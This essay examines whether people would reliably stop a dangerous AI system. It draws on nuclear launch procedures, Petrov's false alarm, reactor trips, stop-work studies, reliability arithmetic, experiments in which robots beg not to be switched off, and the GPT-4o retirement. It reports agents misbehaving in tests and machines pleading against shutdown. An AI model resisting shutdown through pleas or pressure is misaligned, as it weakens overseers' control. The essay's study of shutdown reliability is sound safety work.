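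If Vaughan is right, an on-call team's failure would begin months before the emergency and would seem sensible at the time. A company that regularly tests whether its AI agents can hack is especially prone to this failure, because its staff routinely see alarming logs. OpenAI's on-call staff may have had this problem on 27 June 2026, when they found agents using a message board and let the test continue.

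Investigators looking back after a disaster can nearly always find a shortcut that the organisation tolerated, and most shortcuts never lead to a disaster. But an organisation can find evidence of these habits while things are still going well. Before July 2010, Enbridge could have counted from its records how often its operators had run a pipeline past the ten-minute limit.

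## Whether rules, drills and default settings make people reliable

Enbridge had a rule that would have kept its pipeline off, but its operators had grown used to breaking it. The US Air Force does far more than write rules. It selects, trains and tests missile officers so that they will carry out one order within minutes, even though they will probably never receive it and it would kill enormous numbers of people.

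### How a launch order reaches the crews

Only the president can order an American nuclear launch. Knight-Boyle (2025) describes the procedure in *All the King's Weapons*. The president proves his identity to a military command centre with a code. The centre then broadcasts an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time and codes to authenticate the order and unlock the missiles. Each launch crew opens a safe and compares the authentication codes with those on a sealed card. Land-based missiles could take off two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can recall them.

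Under the two-person rule, no officer can launch a missile alone. Two officers serve together in an underground control centre, and both must turn their keys at the same moment. They keep the keys in a small red box with two combination locks, so neither officer can open it alone, according to University of Arkansas Press' *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016).

This rule lets either officer block a launch, so the Air Force compensates with extra crews. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five two-officer crews. A crew votes to launch when both its officers turn their keys, and two votes launch the missiles. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. That is right only if the six make up three whole crews. Four refusals in four different crews would stop the launch, because only one crew could still vote for it. If each officer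 independently had a 70 per cent chance of turning the key (an invented figure), a single crew would vote to launch 49 per cent of the time, but at least two of the five would do so about 80 per cent of the time.

The Air Force also screens the officers. It can take them off duty because of bad debts, a death in the family or medicine that causes drowsiness, and colleagues must report anything worrying. A temporary removal does not count against an officer, which presumably makes officers more willing to admit a problem. Trainees complete 25 to 30 simulator sessions on their first course and more at their base. They then practise constantly and take tests at least once a month, until their responses are "automatic and without any margin for error".

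Crews also rehearse stopping a launch. Every day they use the real code to send the missiles a command that inhibits launching. An AI company could similarly revoke a working agent's credentials every day, which would test whether the shutdown works and get the on-call staff used to doing it.

### What the tests found

According to a persistent rumour, the Air Force once sent crews a launch order they believed was real, and up to a third refused. The rumour probably comes from the film *WarGames*, which opens with a secret test that 22 per cent of crews fail, as Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007) recounts. In an online discussion, *ICBM missile crews refusing to launch?*, nobody could supply a source for it. One contributor, who said he had worked with Air Force nuclear weapons, thought commanders would have tried a realistic order only in a simulator, because a mistake with real missiles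 would be catastrophic. There is no good public evidence of how many officers would refuse.

The documented failures are of competence. In 2013 inspectors tested 11 missile crews from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota on a launch simulator and rated three of them unqualified. The base avoided failing the inspection because inspectors averaged the crews' marks with those of support staff such as cooks, according to Government Executive's *Air Force Missileer Weaknesses Worse Than Previously Thought* (2014). By September, 11 of 12 crews had earned top ratings, though retraining may have only made them better at passing inspections rather than at the job.

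There is some reason to suspect the latter. The Air Force decertified at least 34 launch officers over cheating on the monthly test, Fox News reports. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ran the command responsible for the missiles, endorsed a review that blamed leaders for relentless testing meant to eliminate all human error. He called the approach "unrealistic", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*. Cheating also makes the extra crews less useful, because officers who copy the same answers share the same mistakes.

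### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to be a missile officer. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) recounts that the Air Force told a board of inquiry he had no "need to know" whether a launch order was lawful. Hering replied that he did, "because I am a human being". He lost his career and became a long-distance lorry driver, then a counsellor. Decades later he told Slate's writer that he would ask the question again.

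Authentication could not settle his question, because it shows that an order came from the president, but not that the president is sane or the order lawful. American military law requires officers to disobey unlawful orders, but a crew with two minutes and 150 characters to go on can hardly judge whether an order is lawful. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the people at the command centre, and probably the general in charge of nuclear forces, would be in a position to object. Robert Kehler, who once held that general's post, told her that if a president called without warning to ask for a strike, he would want to know why before doing anything.

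So the system keeps some judgement near the top and removes as much as it can lower down. It may be less successful at removing doubt. In a case brought by another discharged officer, a lieutenant colonel testified that worries about using nuclear weapons were common among people in missile training (U.S. Claims Court, 1989). By dismissing Hering, the Air Force may mainly have taught the others to keep their worries to themselves.

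An engineer who receives a shutdown order would also know who sent it but not whether it was right. The engineer has much less reason to insist on finding out before obeying, because the company can usually restart the system. The two-person rule guards an act that nobody can undo, and with a dangerous AI agent, restarting it is more likely to be that act than shutting it down. A company could therefore let one person stop a system and require two to restart it.

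### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of someone who did well by not following procedure. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported five missiles launched from the United States, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. He was supposed to report the attack to his superiors, who would have consulted the country's leader about a counterattack. The missiles would have taken about 25 minutes to arrive. The AI Incident Database quotes him as saying there was "no rule about how long we were allowed to think" before reporting.

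Petrov reported a malfunction. He had a "funny feeling" about the warning, and he later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. The warning was false because a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, and the software that should have filtered out the error had failed. RFE/RL reports that his superiors praised him at first but later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

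Petrov may not have prevented a war by himself. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nuclear retaliation would have needed confirmation from several sources. He is also famous because his guess was correct, and an officer who dismissed a real attack as a false alarm would have reasoned in much the same way.

Petrov's example is a poor guide for an engineer with an AI alarm, because the engineer's more dangerous mistake is to dismiss a real one. Believing a false alarm might have led to millions of deaths in Petrov's case, so a strong suspicion of error was a good reason to hold back. An engineer who does the same usually causes only an unnecessary pause. OpenAI's on-call staff made a judgement rather like Petrov's on 27 June 2026, but the warning they dismissed was real.

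### Rockets and reactors

Rocket ranges have long employed people to destroy expensive rockets if they become dangerous. Before each launch at Cape Canaveral, engineers work out where debris could fall and draw limits that the rocket must not cross. A range safety officer watches the flight and sends a command to destroy the rocket if it crosses one. The officer works for the range, not for the people who would lose the rocket and its cargo. When the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, its two boosters flew on, and the officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. The boosters carried explosives on every shuttle flight, so range safety officers had to be ready to send a command that could kill astronauts.

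The officer doesn't need to argue about the value of the satellite during the flight, because everyone accepted the limits beforehand. Many rockets now check their own position against the limits and destroy themselves without a human command. The stop can still be slow. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the automatic system set off its explosives.

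Nuclear reactors also stop automatically. In a common design, four sets of sensors monitor conditions such as power and pressure, and the reactor shuts down if any two sets detect a dangerous level. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the electricity fails, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. Operators can also shut the reactor down by pressing a button. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had several unplanned shutdowns a year, and now it often goes a year without one. Plant owners achieved this mostly by fixing the faults that caused unnecessary shutdowns, while keeping the automatic rule.

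Both systems depend on a measurable limit. Engineers can calculate where debris will land or when fuel will overheat, but nobody can measure as well whether an AI agent is pursuing the wrong goal. People still have to manage what happens after an automatic stop. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down within seconds of the first fault, but the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

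### Permission for anyone to stop

Many industrial companies give every employee stop-work authority, the right to halt a task that looks unsafe without asking a manager. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011) reports a survey of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. Although 97 per cent said their company had such a policy, the respondents intervened in only 39 per cent of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw.

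Few of those who kept quiet blamed their bosses. About a quarter said the other person would become defensive or angry, and a fifth said that speaking up would make no difference. Both concerns had some basis. Respondents reported that people reacted defensively to 27 per cent of interventions, carried on regardless after 21 per cent, and later went back to the unsafe behaviour 52 per cent of the time. Together, these figures suggest that fewer than one in five observed unsafe acts stopped for good.

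The survey relies on people's memories of their own conduct, and the consultants who ran it sell training in how to intervene. But a safety specialist quoted by SHRM gives similar reasons for staying silent, including being new to a crew, intimidation and pressure from colleagues. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and also found that whether workers stop a job depends on the circumstances as well as their willingness.

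The findings in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) are much more encouraging. Over three months, one of the researchers accompanied six repair crews at a water utility. The crews often stopped work. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew handed at least one job back to the dispatchers, usually because another crew had better equipment or more people. The crews did not have to justify the decision, and they hardly thought of it as a safety matter.

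Written procedures had little effect on whether crews stopped work. Havinga and his co-authors saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop only once, when a job turned out to be inside a railway corridor and needed a rail observer. Crews ignored checklist items they considered impossible, because the next crew would have faced the same problem. They were also less willing to stop if customers had no water or no replacement crew was available.

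The two studies measured different things. Handing over your own job is easier than telling a colleague to stop, and a water crew that stops is not accusing anyone. An AI company could try to make a shutdown more like a handover. An engineer who can move a hospital's work to an older model before stopping the new one no longer has to weigh danger against an outage. This helps only if a backup is ready and does not have the same fault.

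### One person, several people or everyone

The number of people who must act matters as much as how reliable each of them is. Suppose that to shut down a system, one person must raise the alarm, a second judge it, a third authorise the stop, a fourth pass on the order and a fifth carry it out. If each person is 95 per cent likely to act, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is invented, as are the probabilities in the examples that follow.

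Suppose three executors each have a 70 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous system and a 1 per cent chance of stopping a safe one.

| Who must act | Chance of stopping a dangerous system | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 per cent | 0.0001 per cent |
| Any two | 78 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| Any one | 97 per cent | 3 per cent |

If any one of the three people can stop the system, a stop is missed only when all three fail, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. However, this produces about three times as many false stops as a single executor would. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is. If a missed stop is ninety-nine times worse than a false one, letting any one person stop the system is better than requiring two as long as more than about one alarm in 640 is real. If the two errors are equally harmful, it is better only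 if more than about 13 per cent of alarms are real.

Psychologists have found that giving more people the switch can make each of them less likely to use it, and the table assumes this does not happen. In an experiment that EHS Daily Advisor cites, 70 per cent of people who were alone went to help a woman who seemed to have fallen, but only 7 per cent did if someone else was in the room. The 7 per cent is an extreme case, because the other person was working for the experimenters and deliberately did nothing. When Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, who ran the experiment in the 1960s, paired strangers who were both real participants, at least one of them helped in 40 per cent of pairs, compared with the 91 per cent expected if the two had acted independently.

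Something similar could cancel the benefit of having three executors. If the presence of the others lowers each one's chance of acting from 70 per cent to below about 33 per cent, the three together are less likely to stop the system than one person alone. A rota that names one engineer as responsible, but leaves the others free to act, might avoid this.

### When everyone fails for the same reason

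The 97 per cent figure also depends on the executors failing independently. They may all be reading the same misleading log or waiting for the same manager. They may copy one another, as the officers do in the threshold model, or a single telephone failure may prevent the order from reaching any of them.

Engineers often allow for such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that one component fails when needed, and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause shared by all the components. If there are n components and any one is enough, the probability that all of them fail is approximately:

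βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

Each of the three executors has a 0.3 chance of failing (Q). If a fifth of their failures share one cause, β is 0.2. The chance that all three fail is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 from the shared cause plus (0.8 × 0.3)³, or about 0.014, from independent failures, which totals about 0.074. The chance of stopping the system falls from 97 per cent to about 93 per cent, and missed stops become nearly three times as common.

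Adding executors hardly helps. A fourth would raise the chance of a stop to 99 per cent if failures were independent, but only to about 94 per cent with the shared cause, and adding more would not raise it further. Reducing β would help more, for example by having one executor in another company who sees different data and reports to someone else. Engineers can estimate β for equipment from maintenance records, and it is commonly no more than about 10 per cent. Nobody has comparable records for people deciding whether to stop an AI system, and β may well be higher for people who talk to each other.

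The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had this kind of failure in February 1983. Either of two circuit breakers could shut the reactor down by cutting the power that held up the control rods. Both stuck when the automatic signal came, largely because of poor maintenance, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Both breakers had also failed three days before, but nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at about the same time. Having a person as well as a machine helped because the two were unlikely to fail for the same reason.

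### What a default-to-stop rule changes

A default-to-stop rule shortens the chain. If software carries out the pause, nobody has to authorise the stop or pass on an order. The alarm must still sound, nobody must wrongly clear it, and the pause must work. If each of these steps has a 95 per cent chance of going right, the system stops about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the five-step chain. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would improve reliability by less than this as long as staff have to carry out the pause.

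An automatic pause stops the system even when people are asleep, undecided or unreachable. The common causes of a missed stop that remain dangerous are a monitor that fails to detect the problem and a team that confidently agrees on an innocent explanation.

So it matters who can clear the alarm. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a real danger is harmless. If any one of them can clear the alarm, the system wrongly keeps running about 66 per cent of the time. If all three must agree, that falls to 2.7 per cent, or about 7 per cent with the shared cause in the previous example. A company that lets any reviewer clear an alarm would therefore behave much of the time as though it had no default-to-stop rule.

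People may also disable a default that gets in their way. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that before 1977 crews had to set the eight-digit code that unlocked their missiles to all zeros, which made the code useless. The Air Force denied this, and Blair defended his claim in a paper from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. If he was right, commanders who worried mostly about a failure to launch had disabled a safeguard against launching by mistake. An AI company could similarly weaken a default-to-stop rule by raising the alarm threshold after every annoying pause.

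### What a drill can measure

A drill can show whether the phone numbers work, whether the engineer has the right permissions and how long a shutdown takes. It can also reveal a forgotten copy of the model, if someone checks for one. These are good reasons to hold the kind of exercises that Sobel's amendment would have required of British data centres.

Estimating a small failure rate takes many drills. If a team passes 20 in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 successes in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to emergencies like those in the drills.

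The larger problem is that a shutdown drill tests people's ability far better than their willingness, because they usually know it is a drill. An engineer who stops a pretend system loses no money and angers no customers. Similarly, the Minot inspections could measure whether officers knew the procedure, but not whether they would turn the keys if they believed millions of people would die.

An organisation can conceal that it is running a drill, but people may then mistake the drill for a real emergency. In November 1979, according to the U.S. Space Force, the missile-warning centre at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado planned to test new software by simulating a world war on an offline backup system. The false attack appeared on working warning displays, and officers began preparing for a real one. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency wrongly warned residents of an incoming missile, and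 Knight-Boyle notes that the agency took 38 minutes to send a text message correcting the mistake. Federal investigators later found that the employee who sent the warning said he had mistaken a drill for an actual attack.

AI companies can run more realistic drills than missile crews because, unlike the crews, they can carry out the order. Netflix has for years used a program called Chaos Monkey, which randomly shuts down working servers during office hours so that engineers build services that survive the loss. An AI company could likewise order an engineer to stop a real but minor agent, without revealing that the order was a test, and see whether the engineer obeyed. It could then gradually move on to more valuable systems. Each drill would cost something, and the company would probably stop well before reaching its main product, so willingness to shut that product down would remain the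 hardest to measure.

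## Whether evidence about soldiers and plant operators applies to AI staff

A company is unlikely to shut down its main product just to test whether its staff would do it, so most of the evidence has to come from people in other jobs. The last column of the table compares an AI executor ordered to carry out a shutdown with a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd, and shows how each difference is likely to affect whether the executor obeys.

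| Feature | Soldiers told to fire | Plant operators | Staff told to stop an AI system | Likely effect on obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What refusal means | People in the crowd are safer | The process keeps running | The danger, if real, keeps running | Raises it |
| Legal duty | Military law requires obedience to lawful orders | Company rules and safety law | Mostly an employment contract, unless a government order arrives | Lowers it |
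| Punishment for refusing | Prison, sometimes death | Dismissal, rarely prosecution | Dismissal; prison only under some government orders | Lowers it |
| Financial stake | Pay; for some generals, business income | Wages, perhaps a bonus | Often shares, sometimes worth millions | Lowers it |
| Freedom to resign | Little or none | Yes | Yes, often with other employers hiring | Could go either way |
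| Visibility of the harm | People in front of them | Instruments, sometimes a fire | Logs and alerts | Lowers it |
| Time available | Hours to weeks | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | Could go either way: refusals have less time to spread, but so do explanations |
| Organisations involved | Usually one government | One or a few | One for an internal test, many for an escaped agent | Little change for a test; lowers it for an escaped agent |

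Most of the differences lower obedience, but the first one probably matters more than several of the others together, because nobody is asking the engineer to kill anyone. AI staff should not be expected to refuse as often as the armies that Croissant and colleagues studied. The selfish concerns that predict military defection may still apply to them, such as fear for one's income or doubt that the person giving the order will stay in charge.

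Soldiers are a better comparison if the order is to leave a dangerous system running. If an engineer thinks an agent is attacking a hospital and a manager says to let it continue, the engineer can refuse by switching the agent off. The engineer's conscience is then a reason to shut it down, and the engineer may not need anyone else to join in.

Plant operators are the closest match to AI staff overall. Enbridge's control room and OpenAI's on-call staff both had ambiguous readings, an innocent explanation for them and a process they could easily stop. But a capable AI system, unlike a pipeline, might mislead or pressure the people meant to stop it.

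### Duty, punishment and leaving

Soldiers usually know whose orders to follow, but in an AI company even senior staff may not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and urges the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". If only the executives can order a stop, an engineer who disagrees with them has no one else's orders to follow.

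An engineer may also fear being punished for shutting a system down. AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers in AI, followed six named people who had raised concerns. One still works for the company they raised concerns about, three founded organisations, and one won a legal case but cannot find work. We can't tell from six well-known cases how often companies punish people who raise concerns, but other employees have probably heard of some of these cases. AIWI also found sixteen cases in the past year in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

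In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy that protects employees who raise safety concerns. The policy should help an engineer who reports a strange log, but reporting a concern is a much smaller step than taking a product away from its customers.

AI staff can act on principle more easily than soldiers because they are free to resign, while a soldier who walked out over an order could face prison. Fortune (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left in March 2026 over the dispute about military use of AI. However, the people who leave over safety are probably the ones most willing to stop a dangerous system, so a company that loses enough of them may have a less willing team in an emergency. A resignation during the emergency would also remove someone who knew how the system worked.

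### People asked to switch off a robot

Engineers might also hesitate because the machine seems alive. Psychologists have tested this with robots. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with an expressive face. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which made either clever or stupid suggestions and was either polite or pushy about them.

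Participants had learned from the instructions that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality. After the game, the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, and it begged them not to. Its speech slowed down as they turned the dial.

Everyone switched the robot off, taking an average of 34.5 seconds when it was clever and polite and 11.8 seconds when it was stupid and pushy. Forty-nine people took part, but a software fault and other problems left only 38 in the analysis, with eight to eleven in each of the four groups. Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results.

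Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, ran a larger experiment with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with the robot, which was either chatty or businesslike. Participants then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

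| | Left the robot on | Tried to switch it off | Average hesitation of those who tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot objected | 13 of 43 (30 per cent) | 30 | 10.0 seconds |
| Robot stayed silent | 1 of 42 (2 per cent) | 41 | 4.7 seconds |

Eight of the fourteen people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. The robot's chattiness made no significant difference to whether people switched it off. People who switched it off despite its objection hesitated longer if it had been businesslike, perhaps because the outburst surprised them more.

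The two experiments seem to disagree about whether a plea can keep a robot on. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because if the true rate of refusal in the first had been 30 per cent, the chance of all 38 people complying would have been less than one in 700,000. The experiments used different robots and participants, but they also worded the request differently. Bartneck and colleagues gave an instruction, while Horstmann and colleagues offered a choice, and three people who left Nao on said they did so because they had been given a choice. OpenAI's procedure gives responders the "option" to end an experiment. A direct instruction might work better, though nobody has compared the two wordings in an AI company.

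An earlier experiment by Bartneck and others, which Horstmann and colleagues describe, also suggests that people readily obey instructions to mistreat a machine. It copied one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, but with a robot receiving the pretend electric shocks. Every participant went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40 per cent in the matching study with a human victim. Participants showed compassion for the robot but obeyed despite their discomfort.

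Later studies mostly support the idea that a machine's social qualities affect the people who switch it off. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that people reacted very negatively to a robot's ordinary turn-off movement. It also summarises a 2024 experiment by Őrsi and colleagues, in which people who liked robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on.

Language models have no body to slump forward, so they may arouse less sympathy at that moment, but they are much better at conversation than these robots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) comes closest to testing them. Its May 2025 experiment had a recruitment target of 200 people for each of six conditions. Participants talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and rated how its reply made them feel. The situation resembles the robot's plea, but a person who leaves a chat does not switch anything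 off and can come back the next day.

None of these volunteers had been trained to stop a machine, and leaving it on would not have endangered anyone. Horstmann and colleagues' participants had little reason to switch the robot off, so their rate of 30 per cent probably overstates how often an engineer would give in to a plea during an emergency. A trained engineer would also know that a frightened sentence from a model does not prove that the model feels fear.

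Familiarity could instead make AI staff more hesitant. The volunteers had known the robot for ten minutes, whereas an engineer may have worked with a model every day for months. In Horstmann and colleagues' study, the robot's objection delayed people with favourable attitudes to robots but made little difference to those with unfavourable ones. AI staff presumably belong mostly to the first group. Still, the delays in both experiments lasted only seconds. OpenAI's responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the test runs on 19 July 2026, and there is no sign that sympathy for the agents contributed to that delay.

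### The return of GPT-4o

Users' attachment to a model may matter more than the engineers', because users can press a company to reverse a shutdown. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model for most users. Many users protested within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours and soon made GPT-4o available again to paying users.

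Lai analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks; some did both. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how most users felt, but a company under pressure still hears from the users who complain.

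OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models had more adjustable personalities and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. This figure understates the model's appeal because people who did not pay could not choose it.

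This time OpenAI did not reverse the retirement, although users were still protesting. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users built their own versions before the deadline. OpenAI had given about two weeks' notice, and most people were already using the replacement. Even the second withdrawal was incomplete, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

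When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, nobody told users that it was being removed because it was dangerous. A convincing warning might have made them accept the loss more readily. Some people, though, saw users' attachment to the model as a danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A company that had to stop such a model suddenly would face angry users without two weeks to prepare them.

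Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable in June 2026 lasted longer than OpenAI's first withdrawal of GPT-4o, but Fable's users had little time to become attached to it. Anthropic also could not legally give in to them, because the Commerce Department controlled the restart. This legal constraint is a good argument for giving someone outside the company a say over when a dangerous model returns.

A model without customers is far easier to keep shut down. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The public had never used the model, so nobody outside the company had a reason to demand it back.

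### What AI employees stand to lose

The strongest selfish reason for AI staff to keep a system running is probably their shares, or promised shares, in their employer. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic included many "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires" (people with at least $10 million). Few pipeline operators are in that position, and the staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 suggests that a coming share sale can affect behaviour.

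Owning shares doesn't always give staff a reason to delay a shutdown, because a disaster would also reduce the shares' value. Suppose an engineer holds $10 million of shares. Any shutdown of the main product would cut their value by 5 per cent, or $500,000, and a disaster would cut it by 60 per cent, or $6 million. If the engineer considered only their own finances, shutting down would be worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster was more than one in twelve, so even a fairly weak warning could justify it.

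The result changes if the engineer will sell all the shares next week, because a shutdown today would still cost them $500,000 but a disaster next month would cost them no money. A company could reduce this problem by keeping people off the on-call rota in the weeks before they sell, or by making them hold some shares for years. These figures are invented, and most people would also care about a disaster for other reasons.

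### What AI employees have signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list of signatories from its first day, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

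This is good evidence that many AI employees take the danger seriously, which should make them more willing to believe an alarm. In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So belief in the company's mission can be a reason to stop.

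AI staff may also have a reason to carry on if they think a less careful rival would take the lead, since even a justified pause could then seem to make the world more dangerous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that signatories told the public no lab could risk slowing down alone. This argument is much weaker for a single misbehaving agent than for a whole training programme, because ending one test run gives a rival almost no advantage. An engineer would need to distinguish between these two decisions under pressure.

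Signing the letter was fairly safe. It did not ask anyone to pause immediately, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, remained anonymous. Some may have just wanted privacy, but others may have worried about how colleagues or a future employer would react. People who won't publicly sign a letter their bosses support might find it even harder to stop a product their bosses want to keep running.

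### Distrust of government and concern for the AI

Many AI employees also distrust the government that might order a stop. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the military uses that Anthropic had refused. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The total later reached nearly 900, according to Fortune, and employees of both companies also backed Anthropic in court.

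Those employees objected to permitting something harmful, so the letter does not show that they would ignore a shutdown order, but it suggests that they would carefully consider who gave it and why. Several signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had similar worries. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called himself "deeply wary of how any government might use technology this powerful", and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power. They signed anyway, which suggests that some staff would accept a government role in stopping AI if the rules limited what officials could do with it.

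Employees also need a way to find out what their colleagues think. Fortune (2026) reports that Google closed internal mailing lists and a social network after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. This has made it harder for staff to organise. In Granovetter's terms, employees can see fewer of the refusals that might persuade them to join in. That could be useful if staff wanted to resist a rightful shutdown order, but harmful if management wanted to keep a dangerous model running and each engineer thought nobody else objected.

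There is much less evidence about whether staff would hesitate out of concern for the AI itself. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly because the models might have interests that matter morally. An employee who shares that concern should find shutting a model down easier to accept than deleting it. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff known as Roon, who showed no such sympathy for GPT-4o in a November 2025 post: "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

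People chose to sign these public letters, so they may not represent other staff, and none of the letters addressed whether the signatories would carry out a shutdown order. AIWI has invited employees of six leading AI companies to take an anonymous survey about risks and how their employers handle them. It plans to publish a report but will not compare the companies, so an authoriser would not learn which company's staff were more likely to act.
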